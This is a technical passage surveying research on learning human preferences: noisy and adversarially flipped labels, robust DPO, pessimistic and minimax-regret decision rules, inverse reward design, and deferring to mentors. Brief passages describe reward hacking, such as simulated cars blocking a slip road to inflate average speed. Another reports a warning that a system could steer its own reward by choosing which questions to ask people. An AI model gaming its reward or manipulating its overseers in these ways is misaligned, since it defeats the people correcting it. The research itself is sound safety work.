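As with the café-goer, we can use random errors to infer how strong preferences are. Suppose the diner who prefers curry to soup and soup to salad sometimes errs as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If the diner chooses x over y with probability p, then u(x) − u(y) = log(p/(1 − p)). Choosing curry over soup 95% of the time therefore puts curry about 3 points above soup, and choosing soup over salad 73% of the time puts soup about 1 point above salad.

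These numbers are wrong if there is another source of error. Suppose a clerk also records 10% of the choices the wrong way round. The recorded shares become

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p),

or about 86% and 68%. The learner infers 1.8 points and 0.8 points instead of 3 and 1. It still ranks the dishes correctly, but it would choose soup for the diner over a 27% chance of curry with salad otherwise, although the diner prefers the gamble. More data of the same kind would only make the learner more certain of these values.

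If the two kinds of mistake have different rates, the recorded majority can favor the wrong answer. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A, but the system records 40% of their choices as votes for B and makes no errors in the other direction. Then A's recorded share is only 42%. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses such a two-rate model. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that asymmetric errors reduce to symmetric ones when the asymmetry comes from the order of presentation, because a comparison means the same when we swap the two answers and the label together. Error rates of 30% and 10% for the two positions would average to 20%.

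Designers can also ask people how strong their preferences are. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that models trained on graded answers made far fewer confident errors and were less confident when preferences were slight. With graded answers, designers rely less on error frequencies to infer the strength of a preference, although people may use the grades differently.

### Decisions about uncertain cases

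Uncertainty about the situation can reveal a person's preferences even if they make no mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study this using a framework called *inverse decision theory*. Their example is an emergency room doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating somebody who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat somebody who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c from treating and q(1 − c) from not treating, so the doctor should treat when q is at least c. A doctor who treats whenever the probability is at least 10% therefore regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

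If a perfect test showed who was having a heart attack, all doctors would make the same decisions whatever their c, and no amount of data would reveal c. Borderline patients are the informative ones. To find c to within ε, a learner only needs to see one patient whose q is within ε below c and one whose q is within ε above it. If each kind appears with probability at least pε, the chance of missing one of them after m patients is at most 2 exp(−mpε). Therefore log(2/δ)/(pε) patients are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ. If the values of q are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p is 1, and 185 patients determine c to within 0.02 with 95% probability. If borderline patients are a tenth as common, the learner needs ten times as many patients in total. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can reduce the number of patients needed by more than a constant factor.

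They also show how a learner can handle some systematic errors. Suppose the doctor ignores the electrocardiogram (ECG) and looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner is given this information, it can work out q from those two measurements alone, and the same number of patients is enough. If it assumes that the doctor used the ECG, the doctor will appear to treat some patients with a low q and send home others with a high one, so no value of c fits. If the learner isn't told what the doctor ignored, it can include every possibility in its class and infer what was ignored together with c. That works under an additional technical condition, but the number of patients then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

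Even unlimited data don't determine c if the learner assumes only that the doctor's decisions are nearly optimal. The results also require that the learner knows the true probabilities and that the doctor minimises expected cost, which people often fail to do.

### A good choice that looks like a mistake

Some apparent mistakes come from a choice model that leaves out future reward, as in the chess example. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. One video clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both clips total −2 points, so a learner that compares only the rewards within each clip predicts that people will pick each clip half the time. But most people would surely pick the clip that shows progress.

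*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead compare the regret of each clip, its shortfall from the best possible behaviour. If nothing depends on chance,

regret = V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the best total reward available from a state. From the start, V is −5. The clip that approaches the goal costs 2 points and leaves 3 still to pay, so its regret is 0. The clip that moves away costs 2 and leaves 7, so its regret is 4. The probability of choosing a clip is a logistic function of the difference in regret, which gives 98% for the clip that approaches the goal.

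Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one. The usual model doesn't guarantee this if the comparisons contain no errors, if histories can differ in length, or if each clip shows only one step. In a grid world, the regret model also predicted real people's preferences better and tended to lead to better policies. The regret model assumes that people recognise good behaviour when they see it, which is less plausible when they have little expertise. It also assumes that they judge decisions by their quality rather than by luck, and so would disapprove of buying a lottery ticket even if it won.

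A measured error rate can include disagreement about the standard used to count errors. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's labels contradicted the official reward in 60% of comparisons on one simulated task and 55% on another, and attributes this to noisy labelling. But random guessing would contradict the reward only about 50% of the time, so people may have been judging something other than the official reward.

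### Correcting flipped labels

Much recent work on mistaken labels concerns *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons between answers without first building a separate reward model. Let L(x, y) be the training loss for treating x as the better answer. If a known share ε of labels are flipped at random, developers can replace the loss for a pair labelled "x is better" by

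[(1 − ε)L(x, y) − εL(y, x)]/(1 − 2ε).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this formula robust DPO. It works because the effects of wrong labels cancel out on average. If x is better, the label is right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε. Weighting the two corrected losses by these probabilities and adding them eliminates L(y, x) and leaves L(x, y). The denominator is zero at ε = 0.5, where labels are right half the time and carry no information.

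According to the guide, 5–20% covers most real error rates. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates a much wider range for four public datasets: 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP. At a 20% error rate, the formula multiplies the two losses by about 1.3 and −0.3. At 48%, the factors are about 12 and −11, so small random variations in the data have large effects. These estimates may also count genuine disagreement as error, because there is no independent record of what the raters really preferred.

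A single rate is also unrealistic, because people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flipping probability for each comparison. If the flipping model is right, training on the flipped labels has the same optimum as training on clean ones. The paper also guarantees that the learner finds the flipping model quickly, but only if it starts from an accurate account of the true preferences, which is hard to get from flawed labels.

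*PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or a near tie. In tests with a small language model, the researchers swapped 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the training pairs, and the method did best at every rate. Random swaps are a mild test, though, because they don't favour any particular wrong conclusion.

Researchers also differ on how much error is tolerable. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), prove that learning can still be effective at moderate error rates if the data are well structured. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error in a different kind of training, where the labels are supposedly correct answers. Error rates of 20–30% already reduced accuracy. At 50%, none of the improved algorithms tested made up for the errors, and all scored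 3.1–7.3% below ordinary training on clean data. The two results are compatible, because learning can succeed and still be worse than with correct labels.

### Errors that don't average out

If a confident tone misleads most raters on some question, hiring more raters makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. A similar limit appears in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026), which bounds the error of a learned reward when the learner has to use an imperfect model to infer relevant facts it can't see, such as a user's beliefs and goals. One part of the bound shrinks as people make more comparisons, but another depends on how wrong the model is, and more comparisons don't reduce it.

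Hidden differences among raters cause a similar problem. Suppose half of them answer at random, while the other half are twice as sensitive to differences in reward as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If one answer is truly better by 1 point, 69% of all raters choose it, and a learner that treats all raters alike infers an advantage of 0.8 points. If the answer is better by 3 points, the learner infers only 1.1, because the raters who answer at random keep the share choosing it below 75%.

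Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give each rater a reliability s that depends on known characteristics, such as age or expertise. The probability of choosing a over b is then

1/(1 + exp(−s(r(a) − r(b)))).

A rater with reliability s = 0 guesses, and one with a negative s tends to pick the worse answer. The algorithm alternates between improving its estimates of the rewards and of the raters' reliabilities. It also produces confidence intervals, so a system can choose the answer whose interval has the highest lower limit.

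The data alone can't separate reliability from reward. Reversing the sign of every s and every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, just as an anti-rational planner with a reversed reward produces the same behaviour as a rational planner with the original reward. Liu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming part of the formula for s is known in advance. They also assume all raters share one reward function, so a rater with unusual values may look unreliable.

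Deliberate corruption is worse than random error because an attacker can choose which answers to change. If 60% of people prefer A to B, flipping a random 10% of the answers reduces A's share to 58%. An attacker who can change 11% of the answers can reduce it to 49%.

If the learner keeps every hypothesis that contradicts at most k answers, an attacker who can change at most k answers can't make it reject the true one. But the remaining hypotheses may continue to disagree on a substantial share of questions, however many the learner asks. Suppose a rival hypothesis differs from the true one on 200 of 1,000 questions, and an attacker reverses the correct answers to 100 of those. Each hypothesis now contradicts exactly 100 answers, so the learner can't tell which is true. An attacker who controls 10% of the answers can therefore keep the learner from ruling out a hypothesis that is wrong on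 20% of questions, even with a million questions.

### Several answers from an imperfect demonstrator

Mistakes in demonstrations do less damage if the learner can give more than one answer. Joshi and colleagues had studied learners that see only correct answers, but Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, make no assumption about the demonstrator's quality. Their learner knows a class of N possible reward functions and sees one demonstrated answer to each training question, without a score. It then gives k answers to each new question and is scored on the best one. The aim is to come within ε of the demonstrator's average score with probability at least 1 − δ.

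Suppose there are two possible answers, only one of them is good, and the demonstrator gives the good one 52% of the time. To come within one percentage point of the demonstrator's success rate, a learner that gives one answer must work out which answer is more common. Detecting such a small difference takes on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations, or 10,000 for a margin of ε = 0.01. A learner that gives two answers can return both, so it doesn't need to infer which is better.

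For imperfect demonstrators in general, Chakraborty and Ma prove that going from one answer to two or more reduces the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case from the order of 1/ε² to 1/ε. Further answers reduce the part that depends on the size of the class in proportion to 1/log k. Their upper bound for two or more answers is

(3 log N/log k + 3 log(1/δ) + 1)/ε.

With 1,024 reward functions and both ε and δ at 5%, about 800 demonstrations are enough for two answers and about 500 for four. If the learner must match the demonstrator under every reward function in the class at once, the improvement to 1/ε remains, but the further gain from increasing k can disappear.

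The guarantee is only relative to the demonstrator, so if the demonstrations are poor, the best of the learner's answers may be poor too. Somebody also has to recognise the best answer. This may be easy when the answers are computer programs that must pass a test, but a patient who receives two conflicting treatment plans may be no better able to choose between them than the learner was.

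## How should a system act while the hypotheses still disagree?

An agreement learner can decline to rank two journeys, but a system that books travel still has to book one. Suppose the traveller's weight w lies between 1/3 and 3/5, as before, and the available journeys are (3, 2), (2, 3) and (2.45, 2.45), which score 2 + w, 3 − w and 2.45.

### Four rules for one booking

| Journey | Lowest score | Highest score | Largest regret | Average score if all weights are equally likely |
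|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 2.33 | 2.60 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| (2, 3) | 2.40 | 2.67 | 0.20 | 2.53 |
| (2.45, 2.45) | 2.45 | 2.45 | 0.22 | 2.45 |

*Pessimism* means choosing the option whose lowest plausible value is highest. A pessimistic system books (2.45, 2.45) because that journey is worth 2.45 whatever w is, while either of the other two might be worth less.

An option's regret at a given w is how far it scores below the best option. *Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Under this rule the system books the journey (2, 3). Its largest regret is 0.20, at w = 3/5, where (3, 2) scores best. The largest regret for (2.45, 2.45) is about 0.22, at w = 1/3, where (2, 3) scores best.

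A system with a prior over w can maximise expected value instead. If all weights are equally likely, it books (2, 3). If the average weight under its prior is above 1/2, it books (3, 2). It never books (2.45, 2.45), because under any prior the better of the other two has an expected value of at least 2.5. The journey the pessimistic system books, (2.45, 2.45), therefore can't be the traveller's favourite.

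Tossing a coin between (3, 2) and (2, 3) gives an average of 2.5 for every w, so even a pessimist should prefer the coin if the traveller cares only about the average score. Randomising also reduces regret. If the system books (3, 2) with probability 37.5% and (2, 3) otherwise, its average regret is at most 0.125.

Another rule is to keep the status quo unless the change is an improvement under every hypothesis. The economist Truman Bewley proposed it in 1986 for people who can't assign precise probabilities. If the traveller currently takes (2, 2), all three journeys are improvements for every w, and the system may switch to any of them. If the traveller currently takes (3, 2), the system changes nothing, because both alternatives would be worse at w = 3/5.

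### What the rules take for granted

What a pessimistic system chooses depends on where each hypothesis sets the zero point of its scores, which the traveller's choices don't reveal. Suppose we add 5w to every score. For any given w, all journeys gain the same amount, so the traveller's choices stay the same. But the lowest scores are now 4 for (3, 2), 4.33 for (2, 3) and 4.12 for (2.45, 2.45), so a pessimistic system books (2, 3).

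Minimax regret doesn't have this problem, because regret is a difference between two scores under the same hypothesis. But it does depend on the unit used for scores under each hypothesis. If scores count ten times as much whenever w is above 1/2, the largest regret for (2, 3) rises to 2 points and the system books (3, 2). An option that the system doesn't take can also change its decision. If the journey (5, 0), which scores 5w, becomes available, it scores 3 at w = 3/5. The largest regret is then 0.40 for (3, 2) and 0.60 for (2, 3), so the system books (3, 2) instead of (2, 3).

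The status quo rule needs no prior, zero or unit, but it needs a status quo that people find acceptable. Pessimism protects people only if some option is acceptable under every hypothesis. For a booking system, last week's journey might be a safe default. For a system that gives insulin to a person with diabetes, doing nothing is dangerous, so the designers would have to choose another default, such as the dose a doctor prescribed. That choice is a judgement about what the person values. Minimax regret needs no safe default, but the option it selects may still be terrible.

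In 2009, Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier applied minimax regret to Markov decision processes in which the system knows only bounds on the reward. Their system also uses regret to decide what to ask, and can stop asking once the largest possible regret is small enough. In the booking example, the system only has to ask the traveller whether (3, 2) or (2, 3) is better, and it can then book the better journey with no regret.

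### Pessimistic learning from human feedback

Pessimism is now a common approach to learning from a fixed set of human comparisons. Let J(π, r) be the average total reward of policy π under reward function r. The learner starts from a reference policy, such as a language model before this round of training, and proceeds as follows.

1. It finds the reward under which the observed comparisons are most probable.
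2. It forms a likelihood set C of the rewards that fit nearly as well.
3. It chooses the policy π̂ that maximises the lowest value of J(π, r) − J(π_ref, r) over all rewards r in C.

Subtracting the reference policy's value cancels any constant that a hypothesis adds to all values, so the choice of zero no longer matters. It also gives a guarantee. If the true reward r* is in C and the learner could have chosen the reference policy, then

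J(π̂, r*) ≥ J(π_ref, r*).

The new policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The reference policy has an advantage of 0 over itself under every reward, and the learner chose the policy whose lowest advantage is highest, so that lowest advantage is at least 0. The new policy's true advantage can't be below its lowest one.

The same reasoning limits how far π̂ can fall short of any other policy π, including the best one. The shortfall J(π, r*) − J(π̂, r*) is at most

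[J(π, r*) − J(π_ref, r*)] − min [J(π, r) − J(π_ref, r)],

where the minimum is over the rewards in C. This is the most by which a reward in C can understate the advantage of π over the reference. The bound is therefore small if the data pin down how good the best policy is, even if they reveal little about bad policies.

Suppose a canteen can serve 101 dishes. One is worth 1 point, and 100 people have rated it. The others are worth 0 points, and one person has rated each. If a single rating has a standard error of 1 point, the luckiest of the bad dishes will have a rating of about 2.5. A canteen that serves the dish with the highest average rating will almost always serve a bad one. If it first subtracts three standard errors from each average, the good dish gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the luckiest bad dish gets 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so it serves the good dish. But if nobody has rated the good dish,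 this pessimism makes matters worse, because the canteen then has no reason to try it.

Liu and colleagues state such a bound for a system that generates several answers and returns the one whose confidence interval has the highest lower limit. With high probability, and for large enough n, the average shortfall from the best available answer is at most

3q‖I^(−1/2) φ̄‖/√n.

Here n is the number of comparisons, q is the number of standard errors the system subtracts, φ̄ is the average feature vector of the best answers, and I measures how much information a comparison gives about each feature. The middle term is large if the comparisons give little information about the features of the best answers. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound.

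Pessimism can also work with observed behaviour instead of comparisons. Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that a person chooses among actions with random errors, as in econometric models of repeated choice. Their method estimates the long-run value of each action and derives the reward from it. It then plans with that reward, minus a penalty for actions about which the data provide little information. In linear models, the data need only cover what an optimal policy would do.

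This requires the learner to know the person's discount factor and the value of an anchor action in every state. Li and colleagues' bound on the squared error of the estimated action values also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, H. This factor, e^(2H), is about 22,000 for 5 steps and nearly 500 million for 10.

### Pessimism in practice

Suppose answer A has an estimated reward of 1.2, give or take 0.9, and answer B has 0.9, give or take 0.2. A pessimistic system compares their lower limits, 0.3 and 0.7, and returns B. With 16 times as much data, the margins shrink to a quarter of their size. If the estimates stay the same, the lower limits become about 0.98 and 0.85, and the system returns A.

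Liu and colleagues tested this on 805 prompts, with up to 128 candidate answers to each. They compared four selection methods with pessimistic versions of each, using five different numbers of candidates. The pessimistic version chose better answers in 17 of the 20 comparisons. For the simplest method, it scored higher in all five, by 1.7 to 5.7 points on average scores of about 240 to 300. The gains are modest, and the answers were judged by another reward model instead of people.

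The intervals cover only random error in the comparisons. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a Bloody Mary recipe. The estimated advantage of the first answer over the second lies between 0.4 and 2.7 points, so the system would confidently rank it higher. The first answer uses tequila instead of vodka. People might still prefer it, because the second answer drifts into unrelated messages, but the interval doesn't show whether the reward model's scores reflect the wrong spirit.

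A system can also use uncertainty by staying closer to the reference policy where its reward estimates are poor. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten identical reward models on the same data and found that the models scored the same answer quite differently. The paper's method therefore penalises each departure from the reference policy in proportion to the variance of the estimated reward.

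For example, suppose a policy can change in two independent ways, each with a true gain of 1 point. The estimates of these gains have standard errors of 1 and 5 points. An ordinary learner makes each change in proportion to its estimated gain, or makes the opposite change if the estimate is negative. It does worse than the reference whenever the two estimates add up to less than zero, which happens about 35% of the time. A variance-aware learner first divides each estimate by its variance, so the noisier estimate counts for 1/25 as much. It does worse than the reference only 15% of the time.

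Banerjee and colleagues prove that their method is never more likely than the ordinary one to do worse than the reference, provided that errors are independent and normally distributed with known variances. In a simulation with three possible responses, their method reduced this risk from 39% to 0.15%. They then trained 80 language models with each method in seven settings.

| Model and source of the reward | Risk of doing worse than the reference, ordinary training | Risk with variance-aware training |
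|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ten reward models | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

The method made training more reliable but didn't significantly change the average reward in any setting. The benefit shrank when the variances were more alike. In six of the settings, the researchers asked a large model for a range of scores, drew the training reward at random from that range and treated its midpoint as the true reward. The errors were therefore random and of known size, as the method assumes, but real errors may not fit those assumptions.

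Pessimistic systems can also collect new comparisons as they learn. Jia (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, sets up a game between a language model and a reward model. In each round, the system first collects comparisons where its data are thin. Among the reward models that fit the comparisons, it then selects the one that gives the language model the smallest advantage over its predecessor. The system trains the language model to increase that advantage and uses the result as the reference for the next round.

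If the true reward is linear in d known features, total regret over K rounds is at most on the order of κd√K, ignoring logarithms, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound on average regret per round. No method can do better than order d√K. The factor κ reflects how little people's choices reveal when one answer is much better than the other. It is about 22 if rewards can differ by 3 points and 150 if they can differ by 5.

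In experiments, Jia replaced the strict likelihood set with a penalty for fitting the comparisons badly, because searching such a set with neural networks is intractable. On five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics, the method raised the average accuracy of LLaMA2-7B from 48.4% to 57.6%, while the best alternative reached 50.8%. For Qwen2-7B it reached 72.4%, compared with 67.6%. GPT-4 supplied the comparisons, and the benchmarks mostly have correct answers, so these results are better evidence about training in general than about human values.

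### When the designers wrote the reward

Designers often leave something out when they write a reward function by hand. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, in which a system treats the written reward as evidence about what the designers want. The system assumes they chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. It considers a range of rewards that would have made the written one a sensible choice, and picks the plan with the best worst-case result across them.

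Their example is a robot whose designers thought of grass, dirt paths and a target but not of lava. The robot loses 1 point per step and can reach the target in 5 steps, crossing two cells of lava, or in 9 steps without lava. The designers' environment had no lava, so their reward is consistent with any value for it, say from −10 to +10 per cell. At worst, the short route is worth −5 − 20 = −25, while the detour is worth −9, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. A robot that maximised expected value with a prior symmetric around 0 would count lava as 0 and walk through it.

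The robot would also avoid a harmless doormat if its designers hadn't thought of doormats. To avoid lava, it must be able to distinguish lava from other surfaces. If its features describe only how warm the ground looks, and lava looks as warm as a dirt path, no reward function it considers can treat the two differently.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) points out that inverse reward design assumes the written reward leads to near-optimal behaviour. The paper studies rewards that fail in the environment they were written for. In a traffic simulation, for example, the reward is the average speed on a motorway, and the automated cars learn to block the slip road so that nobody can join.

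One method adds a learned correction to the written reward. It trains a policy on the current reward, asks people to compare that policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, updates the correction and repeats. Suppose the written reward gives 10 points to blocking the slip road and 6 to the reference behaviour, but people prefer the reference. Raising the reference to 11 or lowering blocking to 5 would both fit that preference. The method favours lowering, on the assumption that written rewards usually go wrong by overrating some unforeseen behaviour. Where the written reward already ranks two examples correctly, the method tries not to change it. Both biases fade over time, in case the assumptions behind them are wrong.

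Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference. The theorem assumes that people always prefer the behaviour with less regret, that they compare every possible pair, and that the corrected reward fits all their answers. The trained policy is optimal under the corrected reward, so its behaviour has zero regret under that reward, and the reference's can't have less. Because the corrected reward fits people's answers, they never preferred the reference's behaviour, so the trained policy's true regret is no greater.

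The researchers tested the method on motorway traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and a small tomato-watering game. It did better than the reference policy in all four, and it matched or beat every alternative within the allowed number of comparisons. This held even when the reference policy was random. The comparisons came from simulated people who, unlike those in the theorem, made random errors. Each average covers only three runs. In the insulin task, training on the repaired reward for much longer eventually made the results worse.

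### Mixing rewards conservatively

As part of a programme he calls *concept extrapolation*, Stuart Armstrong has proposed that a system should generate several rewards that fit its training data and then maximise a conservative mixture of them. Suppose designers train a system on videos of happy people. The data fit both a reward for making people happy, R1, and a reward for making videos of happy people, R2. Maximising R2 alone could fill the universe with videos, but maximising log R1 + log R2 would produce many happy people as well as many videos.

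The logarithm matters because videos take far fewer resources to produce than happy lives. Suppose a unit of resources yields 1 point of R1 or 1,000 points of R2. A system that maximised R1 + R2 would put everything into videos. With logarithms, the factor of 1,000 only adds a constant, log 1,000, so the system puts half its resources into each. Maximising the smaller of R1 and R2 would put 99.9% into people and 0.1% into videos, but only because of the units in which R1 and R2 are measured. If a unit of resources yielded 1,000 points of R1 or 1 point of R2, the shares would be reversed.

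However, the system uses half its resources on something nobody wants, and if 1,000 such rewards shared the same resources, the right one would get 0.1%. The logarithm also requires positive rewards and a sensible zero for each. No such mixture can produce a compromise between a reward and its exact opposite. Mixing works best when one action satisfies, or nearly satisfies, all the rewards. In the training levels of the platform game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" both fit. When the coin is elsewhere, a conservative player can satisfy both by picking it up on the way to the right.

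The forum post *Reward splintering for AI design* describes how a system might detect that such rewards no longer agree. In its example, people click a survey button if they were happy with a conversation, and they usually smile too. The two signs disagree when someone smiles but leaves before the survey, or clicks at random out of boredom. The post suggests comparing what the system could achieve by maximising each reward separately with what it could achieve by maximising their weighted average.

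Suppose w is equally likely to be 1/3 or 3/5. For the choice between journeys (3, 2) and (2, 3), the best scores under the two weights are 2.67 and 2.6, which average 2.63. Neither journey averages more than 2.53 across the two weights, so the difference is 0.1. For (5, 1) against (1, 2), the difference is zero, because (5, 1) is best under both weights. The measure therefore ignores disagreement that doesn't affect what the system should do. If the difference exceeded some threshold, the system would become more conservative or ask for help.

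### Asking for help

A system that asks only when its hypotheses disagree may need few answers. In the heating example, after n random acceptable temperatures, the next one has a 2/(n + 1) chance of falling outside the approved range. If the system asks each time this happens, it will ask about 14 questions in the first 1,000 proposals and about 28 in the first million. But if each proposal is slightly warmer than the last, it has to ask every time.

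In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described an idealised agent that combines pessimism with asking for help. It considers the most probable models of the world and follows the policy whose worst expected reward under those models is highest. A single number controls how many models it includes, and so how pessimistic it is. At any step it can let a mentor act instead, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent's results eventually become at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability that it calls on the mentor falls to zero.

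Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, avoid causing any kind of event that has never happened before. The designers don't need to specify which events they are worried about. The proof requires an assumption about the agent's class of models, and the agent needs far more computing power than any real system has.

Benjamin Plaut and colleagues instead assume that a single mistake may be irreparable, so they measure harm by the probability of getting through all the steps without one. A system with a 0.1% risk at each step has a 63% chance of disaster within 1,000 steps. They show that, in general, a system is almost certain to cause a catastrophe unless it keeps asking its mentor at a constant rate. But both the share of steps on which it asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor can approach zero if the mentor's behaviour belongs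 to a class that a system could learn when mistakes are harmless, and if what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones.

These guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor makes dangerous decisions, a system that defers to the mentor can make them too.

### Paralysis and fatigue

Cautious systems may end up doing nothing. Hanneke and colleagues' pessimistic learner, for instance, rejected every answer to a new prompt although at least one was good. The wider the class of hypotheses, the more often a change will be worse under at least one of them. If w could be anything from 0 to 1, a system following the status quo rule could never replace (5, 1) with (4, 4), because that would be worse at w = 1, even though most travellers would surely welcome the change.

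A system that compares policies with a reference can always act, because it can carry on as before. But it also keeps the reference's faults wherever it lacks evidence for an improvement. Whether that is acceptable depends on the reference, since keeping a poor bus timetable for another month does little harm, while continuing a poor medical treatment may be worse than taking a risk. Designers can also relax the rule by ignoring very improbable hypotheses, though this introduces a small probability of a wrong decision.

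Another objection is that someone who gets fifty questions a day may start approving everything without reading, and the answers will then contain the kind of mistakes that the guarantees rule out. A system should therefore weigh the burden of each question against what the answer could change. In the booking example, if all weights are equally likely, knowing whether w is above or below 1/2 would raise the average score by only 0.0375. That hardly justifies interrupting the traveller for one trip, but over 200 trips it adds up to 7.5 points.

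*Reward splintering for AI design* suggests asking questions that distinguish between rewards that fit the data well but are hard to maximise together. The post warns that a powerful system might predict the answer to each possible question and so choose its own reward by choosing what to ask. It proposes having people label examples of manipulative questions, but admits that a system could eventually learn to steer those labels too. The system may also be unable to phrase its question. An image classifier can show people the pictures it can't classify confidently, but a more advanced system may be unsure about an abstract concept that people have no word for.

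### When all the hypotheses are wrong

Caution across a set of hypotheses does not help if the truth is outside the set. Each of the four rules would allow a system to move the traveller from (1, 2) to (5, 1), a gain of 2/3 of a point if w is 1/3. But suppose the traveller's w is 1/3, the fast train is always full, and the traveller values a seat at 1 point. The move then leaves the traveller 1/3 of a point worse off, even though it is an improvement under every hypothesis.

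Measuring how much several reward models disagree doesn't solve this problem, because models trained on the same misleading comparisons may make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that using several reward models together reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it.

A wider class of hypotheses would help, but would also cause more paralysis. Another partial remedy is to limit how far the system may depart from a reference policy, whatever its hypotheses imply. People already know something about the results of familiar behaviour, including results that no hypothesis describes. In the train example, a one-week trial would give the traveller a chance to complain about standing.

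Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has pointed out that hypotheses can agree about everything the system can observe and still disagree about what it can't. Suppose a care robot has two accounts of an empty-looking room next door. Both predict the same sounds and camera images, but in one a patient is asleep there. The robot can't tell the accounts apart by checking their predictions, so a limit on the number of wrong predictions doesn't limit the harm to the patient.

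A pessimistic robot would leave the room alone, provided it still considers both accounts. If it has dropped the account with the patient for being more complicated, nothing it observes will bring that account back. Copying a trusted person more closely offers some protection, because that person's usual actions have also been safe for sleeping patients, whether or not the robot could see them. The protection weakens when the robot does something the person wouldn't have done, but the robot can't do better than the person without doing so.

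## What happens when the person's preferences change?

Every rule so far relies on the true value hypothesis staying the same while evidence comes in. Under the agreement rule, new choices can only remove hypotheses from the consistent set. Suppose the first two journey choices have narrowed the traveller's weight w to between 1/3 and 3/5, and then a new job makes speed more important and raises w to 0.7. The learner has already ruled out 0.7, and no later choice can bring it back. Until some choice contradicts all the remaining weights, the learner will still rank (1, 3) above (2, 1), which is correct only when w is below 2/3.

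Under the smallest-set rule, approvals can only enlarge the approved set. The person in the heating example has approved temperatures from 19 to 22 degrees. If they buy a thicker duvet and now accept only 15 to 20, a new approval at 16 extends the approved range to 16 to 22, which still includes temperatures above 20 that are too warm for them.

The maximum-entropy rule mixes old preferences with new ones. Suppose a driver took the free route for a year and then the one-toll route for a year. The average over both years is 0.5 tolls per trip, so the rule gives the driver's current route a probability of only 27%. It gives 12% to the two-toll route, which the driver has never taken.

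### A mistake or a change of mind?

The traveller's third choice, (3, 0) over (0, 7), required w to be at least 0.7, but an earlier choice required it to be at most 0.6. Either a single mistake or a change of taste would explain this. If w rose from at most 0.6 to at least 0.7, the traveller made no mistakes.

The two explanations lead to different bookings. A learner that allows for one mistake can't rank (2, 1) against (1, 3). A learner that assumes the person's preferences changed infers that w is now at least 0.7, so it ranks (2, 1) higher.

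Asking the traveller to choose between (3, 0) and (0, 7) again would help. A traveller whose third choice was a slip will now probably take (0, 7), and one who has come to care more about speed will take (3, 0) again. But a traveller whose weight was 0.8 all along, and whose second choice was the slip, will also take (3, 0). Although the last two travellers want the same thing for today's booking, the difference between them matters for predictions, because someone who has changed once may change again.

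Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated questions in this way on a large scale. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, describing each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

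When people saw the same case more than once, they departed from their own most common answer 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved difficult trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart tended to agree less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). One kind of fitted model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable by both measures than for people who were stable by both.

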